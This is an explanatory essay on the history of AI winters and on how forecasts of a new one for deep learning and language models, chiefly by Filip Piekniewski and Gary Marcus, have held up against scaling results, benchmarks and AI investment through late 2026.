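# Predictions of a new AI winter for deep learning and large language models

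## What an AI winter is and why the past ones suggest another

An AI winter is a period of years when funding for and interest in artificial intelligence fall sharply after a boom. Most histories count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Since 2018 several researchers have predicted another. Three of them wrote down their forecasts early enough that we can check them against later events: the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

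The boom they doubted is based on deep learning, machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is a program built from simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and passes a number on. A computer sets the weights through training. It runs the network on an example, say a photo labeled "cat", measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. After enough examples, the network can label photos it was not trained on.

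A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. It learns from a vast quantity of writing, much of it from the internet. These examples need no labels, because the correct answer is the text that follows each passage. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

### The 1970s

Early AI had few funders and almost nothing to sell, as the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, with no formal competition and no fixed deliverables. The field depended on persuading a handful of sponsors that spectacular success was close. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in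 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations.

One line of AI research fell out of favor for a mathematical reason. The perceptron was an early neural network, in its simplest form a single unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such devices cannot compute. The standard example is "exclusive or", which requires a yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. Each input alone must give a yes, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. With both inputs off, the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, and the unit wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. A network with more layers can compute "exclusive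 or", but nobody at the time knew how to train one. According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), researchers largely abandoned the approach.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. His survey appeared alongside comments by other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He found respectable work in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but very little in the robot-building meant to join the two. He singled out the "combinatorial explosion" as the general cause. A program that chooses among ten moves at each step faces a hundred possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten, and a computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further ahead. Methods that worked on a table-top of toy blocks therefore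 failed on anything bigger. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. However, Haigh reports that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, at Edinburgh, which makes this a less clear case of funders reacting to disappointing results than it first appears.

The American cuts also had a political cause. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes what followed. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, to systems that could understand continuous speech. One of them, HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how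 to run the tests, and some DARPA managers judged the program a failure. The agency canceled the planned five-year follow-up. It also moved money out of robotics, but its funding for the three leading laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, barely fell.

Haigh goes further and denies that the 1970s had a winter. SIGART, the main professional group for AI, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978, and it was growing much faster than the computing society it belonged to. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so it can't rule out funding cuts at the elite laboratories, which Haigh allows may have happened. Still, the growth in membership makes the first winter look like a collapse in Britain and a shift towards applied work in America, which is a weaker precedent than the usual story.

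### The 1980s boom and its end

The second case is much firmer. Its boom came from expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chain them together to reach conclusions. Engineers drafted the rules after interviewing the specialist, then tested and corrected them. The showpiece, XCON, began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders at the computer maker DEC into workable configurations. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM. Senator puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Governments paid as well, partly out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over ten years. Federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million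 in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council.

Some researchers saw the risk early. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), printed in *AI Magazine*, is the transcript of a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the discussion by describing a worst case for five years ahead, though he did not think it likely. Strategic Computing would collapse as its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", Japan would give up, every startup would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

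Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic. He said large companies were filling AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint, the companies' presidents to complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, and research funding to disappear too. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built XCON, doubted this. He argued that buyers with false expectations mostly end up better informed and will try again as long as a fair share of systems prove useful. Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, expected a shakeout among companies but thought government funding would hold steady or grow.

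Ohlander's forecast held for about four years. Then events came close to the worst case that Drew McDermott had considered unlikely. Expert systems were expensive to maintain. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own, and few companies could afford anything like that. The systems were also brittle, and a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. Meanwhile, the market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for the language of most AI programs, collapsed as Sun and others sold cheaper general-purpose workstations. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing research towards numerical supercomputing.

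Good figures for the fall are harder to find than for the rise. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history and only a rough guide, gives a drop in DARPA's expert-system funding from $5.2 million to $3 million by 1989–90. The National Research Council records that the DARPA budget line containing its basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But War on the Rocks, a defence website, puts DARPA's total spending on Strategic Computing at over $1 billion by 1993, so DARPA redirected a good part of the money rather than cutting it. Some went to neural networks, the rival approach, for which the agency announced $33 million over 17 months in November 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

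Sales and invention carried on as well. The survey *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* found that revenues of independent AI vendors more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, although the business made no profit and vendors "came and went by the dozens". AI-related patents in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though looser patent rules no doubt account for some of the increase. The work that became deep learning continued through these years under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

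### The argument from precedent

The case for another winter, in its simplest form, runs like this:

1. In past booms, researchers and companies promised more than their methods could deliver.
2. The people paying noticed.
3. They withdrew their money, and a winter followed.
4. In the present boom, promises again exceed results.
5. So the people paying will notice and withdraw their money again.

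In 2018 Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* argued along these lines, using self-driving cars as the evidence for premise 4. Elon Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road by 2018. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said that for a launch in the early 2020s, safety drivers' interventions would have to fall by more than 60 percent every year, and he did not believe progress was nearly that fast. Premises 1 to 3 also have support from within deep learning. Yann LeCun, who had directed AI research at Facebook, blamed the earlier winters on people who claimed things they couldn't deliver.

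Two cases, one of them disputed, are a very small sample, and a selected one, because people remember them for how they ended. Haigh points out that over-optimistic forecasts from the same era about computer graphics and databases were eventually met and exceeded. Relational databases started out much as expert systems did, with bold claims, university prototypes and startups, and they produced Oracle. Inflated promises come before successes as well as failures. Getting from premise 2 to premise 3 requires the further assumption that funders will lose patience before the gap closes, and the history gives no way to measure that in advance.

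The two past AI winters also had causes other than broken promises. The Mansfield Amendment came out of public anger about the military's role in universities. Cheaper computers made the Lisp machine obsolete, and would have done so even if every expert system had worked perfectly. Reagan-era budget cuts contributed to DARPA's retreat from AI.

In the 1960s and 1970s, a change of policy at one agency could set back the whole field. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, replied to the fear of a new winter that AI now earns significant revenue and depends less than ever on government and institutional money. This gives AI some real protection, but less than it might seem. Expert systems also had paying customers, including DEC, and Schank's mechanism began with disappointed businesses. The protection depends on whether customers pay enough to cover what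 investors have put in, and investors have put in far more this time. Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024, roughly 250 times his figure for 1985 before adjusting for inflation. He also cites a survey in which 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one function, alongside an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The online AI guide Pathmind notes that even a useful system can be a poor investment at a high enough price. A financial bust could therefore happen even if the technology works well.

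Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as the one in expert systems did, deflate slowly to a realistic level, or turn out to have been justified, as the internet boom eventually was. The precedent therefore shows only that another winter is a real possibility, and it is an even weaker guide to when one might come. Piekniewski himself compared a winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to date, and a forecast without a date can never be proven wrong.

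### Three things a forecaster may mean

"Winter" can mean a stall in technical progress, a collapse in funding or a turn in public opinion against AI. These can happen separately, as in the 1990s, when funding and AI's reputation fell while research and sales continued. Anyone who predicts a winter without specifying which kind can claim to have been right if any of them happens.

A technical stall means that new systems stop doing things the old ones couldn't. Evidence for one would be several years of models that are trained with far more computing power but do no better on problems absent from their training data. A steady run of new models that solve problems earlier ones couldn't would be evidence against it. Diminishing returns, where each increase in spending buys a smaller gain than the last, are not a stall, because the gains continue. If one method stops producing gains but another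 takes over, only that method has stalled, and a forecast that the whole field would stall was wrong.

In a funding collapse, the total of investment, research budgets and spending on computers would fall by a large fraction and still be down years later. Senator lists some softer signs, such as companies closing pilot projects and researchers dropping the term "AI" from their proposals. Rising totals would count against a collapse, and so would money moving from one kind of AI to another, as some of DARPA's did in 1988. Bankrupt startups prove little on their own, and neither does a drop in the share prices of AI companies unless spending then falls too.

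Public mood is the hardest to read because it can sour in two opposite ways. People may lose interest in AI because it disappoints them, or turn against it because it works and frightens them. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* who sat on the 1984 panel, told the researchers that the public's fears of lost jobs and privacy were as strong as its inflated hopes. Only a loss of interest is a sign of a winter, and it would show up as falling use and attention. Haigh finds such a fall in attention in a large collection of English texts, where mentions of artificial intelligence had dropped by 2010 to less than a third of their 1980s peak. Heavy use would be evidence against a winter, even if people tell pollsters they dislike the technology. Whether public mood affects funding is also disputed. Schank told the same panel that what the public read in *Time* and *Newsweek* made no difference,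 and that they should worry about the opinion of big business instead.

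## Filip Piekniewski's 2018 forecast and the reply from scaling

Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher who had publicly doubted self-driving cars since 2016, extended his doubt to deep learning as a whole in May 2018. In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) conceded that the boom still looked healthy, with conferences selling out and companies mentioning AI in every press release, but he thought the case for it was already weakening. His evidence concerned the mood of leading researchers, the returns to computing power, self-driving cars and the interest of large companies. VentureBeat (2018) reprinted an edited version of the post that sets out this evidence in full.

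Piekniewski's evidence on mood was his weakest. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and Baidu and was one of deep learning's most vocal promoters. Ng averaged 0.802 tweets a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and 0.263 in 2018 up to 24 May. Piekniewski suggested that Ng was tweeting less because other researchers were challenging his grander claims. But the same table shows that Ng averaged only 0.320 tweets a day in 2015, in the middle of the boom and just before his busiest year. Over the 144 days covered by the 2018 figure, the difference between the 2015 and 2018 rates comes to about eight tweets.

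### The compute chart

Piekniewski's argument about computing power was more serious. Twelve days before his forecast, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had charted the training compute of well-known systems. Since 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI thought that more compute led predictably to better performance, at least in many areas. Piekniewski thought the chart indicated "the exact opposite". The chart plots compute against date and doesn't include performance, so neither conclusion follows from it alone.

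Piekniewski compared newer models with AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 by winning the ImageNet contest, a test of how well programs sort photographs into categories. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He asked whether models a thousand times larger were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred times, and answered that image classifiers had stopped improving at about 100 times AlexNet's compute.

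The figure of 100 is Piekniewski's rough reading. OpenAI gave its estimates in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Its successors VGG and ResNet took 0.098 and 0.117, about 17 and 20 times as much, and the later Xception took 5.0, about 860 times as much. Xception only slightly outperformed the network it was based on, so the flattening was real. The systems that used the most compute included game players such as AlphaGo Zero, which generate their own data by playing. Piekniewski concluded that extra compute helps little without ten times as much data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that data.

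In late 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* described training Transformers, a type of network first used for language, on 300 million images. ImageNet's usual training set has 1.2 million. The new networks matched ResNets with a quarter to half of the compute, and their scores were still rising at the largest size tried. The best one classified 88.55 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, up from Xception's 79 percent. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reached 90.45 percent by increasing compute, model size and data together.

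These gains took far more data and a new kind of network, so Piekniewski was right that compute alone wouldn't produce them, but he was wrong that the data couldn't be obtained. Scores did eventually plateau, with the 2020 model at 90.72 percent and its larger successor at 90.81 on a version of the test with corrected labels. But scores on any test with a maximum have to level off, and a plateau there is weak evidence about what the same methods can do on other problems. Compute is also an incomplete measure of progress, because methods improve too. OpenAI later found that the compute needed to match one standard ResNet halved about every 17 months.

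### Self-driving cars

Piekniewski called self-driving cars by far the biggest blow to deep learning's reputation. In California's reports on test vehicles, cars using Nvidia's system couldn't go ten miles without a human taking over. Tesla had promised a coast-to-coast drive without human help but hadn't delivered it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators reported that its software had spent several seconds trying to identify what was in front of the car, when it only needed to avoid a collision.

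Piekniewski thought the reason was that engineers don't measure reflexes or train machines to have them, because reflexes are hard to put into words. People swerve, for example, before they work out what they saw. Training a network to go straight from camera image to steering command avoids having to describe reflexes, but an image contains far more information than the correct command, so the network can easily learn accidental patterns. Piekniewski proposed training systems to predict everything they were about to perceive. Language models, which later succeeded, also learn by prediction, so his proposal was closer to later developments than his forecast was.

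An update that October, *AI winter* (2018), reported more problems with self-driving cars. Tesla had stopped selling its "full self-driving" option, Waymo's cars near Phoenix struggled with left turns, and a source at General Motors said nothing was on schedule at Cruise, the company's self-driving unit. Piekniewski also corrected readers who thought he had said the hype was already declining. He called hype a lagging indicator and expected the bubble to take a while to deflate.

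This made an undated forecast even harder to test, because a continuing boom no longer counted against it. Piekniewski had also written that he had no idea how deep the winter would be, so a mild dip in 2035 could count as confirmation. The claims he based the forecast on can still be tested, and so can the mechanism he had in mind. He expected enthusiasm for deep learning as a whole to end once people gave up hope for self-driving cars.

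He kept to this view in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* (2019), writing that the bubble was bursting and calling a reported cut in Ontario's AI spending the first serious frostbite of winter. He doubted that GPT-2, OpenAI's new language model, was useful for anything beyond amusement. He also put the chance of Tesla having a million robotaxis in 2020 at zero, and he was right. In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (2021), he admitted that the end was taking longer than he had anticipated but said he was "still pretty convinced". By then Uber and Lyft had both got rid of their self-driving units. The post doesn't mention GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, which had come out a year earlier.

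Piekniewski was a better judge of driverless cars than the executives he mocked. Driverless taxis became a real service, but years later than promised. However, he mistakenly treated driving as a stand-in for deep learning in general. A car has to be right almost every time because a rare error can kill someone. He knew that other uses could tolerate more errors, and in 2021 he contrasted driving with the checkout-free shops his company was working on. A program that drafts text can be useful even if it makes mistakes every day. Language models were the next big success, and the disappointment with cars didn't spread to them.

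### The case for scale

The strongest arguments against Piekniewski's forecast were not written in response to it. In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that AI researchers had spent seventy years building their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but progress then flattened, and a more general method that could use more computing power eventually overtook it. Chess programs won through massive search, and learned systems took over speech recognition and vision. Sutton expected the pattern to continue as computation got cheaper. His argument generalises from a handful of successes and gives no way to tell which general method will keep improving or for how long.

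Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published measurements of one such method in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained Transformer language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The training datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The researchers also varied the networks' shape, the length of the passages and the number of examples per training step.

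They scored each model by its "loss" on text that it hadn't seen. To compute the loss, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign and average over all the tokens. Perfect prediction gives zero. As long as developers divide compute well between a larger model and more data, the loss follows a power law:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

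Here *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends partly on the vocabulary. Increasing the compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, a cut of about 11 percent. Increasing it a thousandfold cuts the loss by about 29 percent. Halving the loss requires 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3. Three successive tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged these diminishing returns themselves, and a sceptic could consider them enough to make the case.

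But the loss is a logarithm, so small differences in it compound over successive tokens. At a loss of 3 the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 5 percent, and at 2.12 it gives 12 percent. Over ten consecutive tokens, the better model gives the true continuation more than 6,000 times the probability. Scaling proponents can therefore cite the same curve, and can add that it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a laboratory could estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

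The curve can't settle the dispute because it measures prediction error, and there was no formula for converting a drop in error into new abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They had no theory of why the law held, and they expected it to level off because nobody can predict language perfectly. Their equations also contradicted each other when extended far enough. The recommended training recipe added data so slowly that, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, one equation predicted a lower error than another allowed for that much data. They thought the compute estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised the recipe to use much more data.

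The same experiments are relevant to Piekniewski's complaint that researchers had to keep fiddling with architectures to get better results. Changing a Transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss, so its exact shape mattered far less than its size. The choice of a Transformer did matter, however, since the LSTM, an older design, predicted tokens late in a passage less well.

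Piekniewski had asked whether a thousandfold increase in parameters would bring qualitatively better results, and had answered "Apparently not." GPT-3 then provided a test at that scale, with 175 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet. The comparison is loose because GPT-3 handles text and AlexNet handles photographs.

Earlier language models usually needed extra training on labeled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often learn a task from 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. OpenAI also trained smaller versions for comparison and reported the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores with examples in the prompt rose faster with model size than scores without them. Given examples of two-digit addition, the full model got every sum right, while the version with 13 billion parameters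 got only about half right. Making the same kind of network larger had produced a qualitative difference.

In a 2020 essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued that a model can reduce its loss a long way by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but can then improve only by getting facts and reasoning right. The last small reductions in loss might therefore be the most valuable, which would explain how abilities could grow while the loss curve flattened. Branwen expected new abilities to keep appearing as models grew, and wrote in a later note that the scaling curves had still not bent. He assumes that better prediction eventually requires something like general reasoning, which Gary Marcus, among others, denies.

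Scaling accounts for only part of the progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence, which predicted that rapid progress would continue, attributed some of it to "schlep", the tedious work of turning a model into a usable product. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had 100 million users by the following February. Still, larger models have kept solving problems that smaller ones couldn't, and Piekniewski was wrong about the general value of compute.

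### Corporate interest and computing capacity

Piekniewski also wrongly inferred in 2018 that corporate interest was "slowly winding down". His evidence was that Yann LeCun had moved from head of AI research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, and that other prominent researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France, which he took as an attempt to secure grants. He admitted that he was reading body language.

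At the time, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing less than $10 million. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) records that the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose 16-fold between October 2022 and October 2025. Share prices can reverse quickly, so chip sales are better evidence. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The slower growth is from a much higher base, and companies losing interest would not be buying more computing power every quarter. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much work all the chips sold to date could do running AI agents. That capacity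 rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

Past AI winters barely affected the growth in training compute. When OpenAI extended its chart back to 1959, it found that the compute used to train learning systems had doubled about every two years until 2012. Computer chips were improving at roughly the same rate, so researchers could keep up without spending much more money. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is much faster than chips improve, and companies have to pay for the difference. Progress that relies on ever more compute is therefore more exposed to a loss of funding now than it was in the 1970s or 1980s.

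## Gary Marcus on a wall for deep learning and a financial bust

Piekniewski argued mostly from image recognition and self-driving cars, while Gary Marcus criticized language models and the scaling laws behind them. Marcus had already set out ten weaknesses of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), where he also warned that overselling it could lead to another AI winter. The science magazine Nautilus published his best-known attack, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT was released. GPT-3 was then the most famous language model.

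### The 2022 essay

Marcus objected that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, so a falling error is weak evidence about whether the model understands anything. He added that the laws are observations, unlike the law of gravity, and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips had arguably begun to slow. Neither point was very controversial, since Kaplan and colleagues had expected their curve to level off eventually.

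More contentiously, Marcus claimed that the trouble had already started. DeepMind and others had trained models larger than GPT-3, and he reported that scaling was beginning to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Google had found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He concluded, much more cautiously than his title suggests, that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

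He illustrated the problem with an experiment that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had run on GPT-3. They asked it to continue a short story in which you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell the mixture because you have a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus took this as a sign that GPT-3 couldn't reason about the most basic everyday things. It's a strange mistake, but a single continuation is weak evidence, because such models pick their words partly at random. The story also reads like the start of a poisoning, and GPT-3 was trained to continue texts plausibly, whether or not the result was good advice.

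The NetHack Challenge gave Marcus clearer evidence. NetHack, a game from 1987, generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't memorize it. At the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. However, the losing networks were far smaller than GPT-3, so the contest couldn't show how larger ones would perform. The result also fits the early stage of the pattern described in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, when programs with built-in human knowledge are still ahead.

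Marcus uses "symbols" to mean codes that stand for things, which a program processes with rules that work whatever the codes stand for. For example, a program with the rule *x* = *y* + 2 can calculate *x* for any number *y*, including numbers it has never processed. A neural network relies on similarity to its training examples, and Marcus thinks that is why it does badly on unfamiliar cases. He wanted hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic AI, that combine neural networks with symbols. His example was Google's spell-checker. It can learn from logs that people who type "teh book" usually go on to type "the book", but it also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", though hardly anyone can have typed "cleopxjqco" before.

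So the essay is a forecast about deep learning alone. Marcus even wrote that the growing interest in hybrids gave him some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years. If hybrids had replaced deep learning, his forecast could have proved right during an AI boom.

### The replies

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Marcus in two posts in June 2022. Marcus had earlier published a list of similar blunders by GPT-2, and Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 avoided many of them. He expected the next models to avoid GPT-3's blunders too. He also suspected that human reasoning might grow out of pattern-matching, in which case relying on patterns wouldn't prevent a model from learning to reason.

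Alexander was right about the blunders, but fixing an example doesn't always fix the weakness behind it. A company can train a model on mistakes that critics have published, and the model may still fail on a slightly different question. Marcus's claim was about classes of error, including made-up facts and failures on unusual cases, so corrected examples can't refute it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more confident and offered less argument. In an essay quoted by Marcus, Altman wrote that computers able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice were only a few years away. He posted "there is no wall" in November 2024, amid press reports that gains from making models larger were shrinking.

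### Progress since the essay

If deep learning had hit a wall, scores on difficult tests should have stopped rising. One such test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports a best score of 8 percent on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2 percent for Fable using tools.

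Scores on ARC-AGI-2 bear more directly on Marcus's argument, because its puzzles require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects rather than exam questions or puzzles, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. About a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, roughly double the score of its previous model. That is very fast progress, but the agent still falls short on more than half of the projects, so Marcus's complaint about reliability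 still has some merit.

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test of novelty, because a model can't have memorized their solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, and many other results assumed it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), for which a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

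These results rule out a general wall in 2022 or since. They are also hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that deep learning does well on cases that fall between familiar examples and badly on anything new.

### Scale or hybrids

Marcus defends himself by saying his target was narrower. In late 2025, he wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that he had been attacking the idea that simply making language models larger would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that many leading figures at NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference, now agreed with him. Even Sutton expressed serious concerns about the current approach in his keynote there.

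Marcus credits much of the progress to other ingredients. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and these models write out long working before they reply. Many can also search the web or write and run programs. In a July 2025 post, Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they got better results by running code. A code interpreter does manipulate symbols in his sense, as does Lean, the proof checker that verified OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

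The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. But the best models had scored under 1 percent when the test came out that March, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the adapted setup.

Scaling proponents can reply that trial-and-error training and longer chains of working are themselves ways of using more compute. They can also point out that code interpreters existed long before GPT-3, but neural networks only later learned to write useful programs for them. Similarly, Lean can reject a faulty proof, but a network had to come up with the proof.

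Handwritten knowledge, like the rules that won at NetHack, plays little part in these systems. Marcus had expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would need, but these systems rely mostly on it. He was right to insist that symbols were useful and that model size alone wouldn't be enough. But developers found what was missing without giving up on deep learning or scale, and the field as a whole never stalled. It is harder to say how much of the progress came from size, because each new model tends to change its size, training and tools all at once. To isolate the effect of size, someone would have to give a small model and a large one the same training and tools and compare the results.

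Some who expect rapid progress also argue that even if a new method were needed, finding one would delay progress only briefly. They say laboratories concentrate on scaling because it still works, and that if it stopped working they would use their researchers and computers to find a replacement. That is plausible, though nobody knows how long the search would take.

In his two November 2026 posts about the AI industry, Marcus doesn't mention the year's mathematics. In one, he complains that models still follow instructions poorly. He also acknowledges an argument that they are improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested.

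### The financial forecast

That last doubt is about money, and it could be correct even if Marcus was wrong about the wall. He has warned since August 2023 that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, might be a financial "dud". In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeated his argument that companies use such similar techniques and training data that none can keep a lead for long. They end up in a price war, which keeps profits small while training gets more expensive. The Claude 5.5 models alone reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. He also expected customers to see poor returns because the models were unreliable.

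The price-war argument doesn't depend on a technical wall. Rapid progress could even make losses worse, since a new model can make the last one obsolete before it has paid for itself. Marcus was also right that OpenAI would struggle to stay ahead. By September 2026 it was seeking a valuation that could lift it back above its rival Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

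His timing was much worse. In September 2025 he called the excitement over Oracle's deal to supply OpenAI with computing power "peak bubble". In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that 2025 would be known as the year of the peak bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell. That meant higher valuations couldn't count against him. Piekniewski's remark that hype lags behind reality had similarly protected his forecast.

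Valuations rose a lot. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October 2026, more than a year after Marcus's "peak bubble" post. Marcus admitted in November that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". Anyone who had sold all their AI shares on his first warning would have missed three years of the boom. His pessimism about Oracle was better timed, as its shares had lost around 61 percent since the "peak bubble" post by the time he wrote *Game over, man* (2026).

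### The share falls of late 2026

On 13 November Marcus thought the end of the AI bubble might finally be near. He reported that over six months Nvidia had lost 29 percent, Oracle 35 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 54 percent. Three days later he wrote that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble".

A change of leadership at Nvidia makes the falls harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November, amid scrutiny over advanced Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. Marcus thought his departure mattered because Nvidia had financed companies that then bought its chips. For example, it had supplied $30 billion of the investment OpenAI received in February. Marcus expected the interim chief, Colette Kress, to make fewer such investments, leaving weaker companies to fail.

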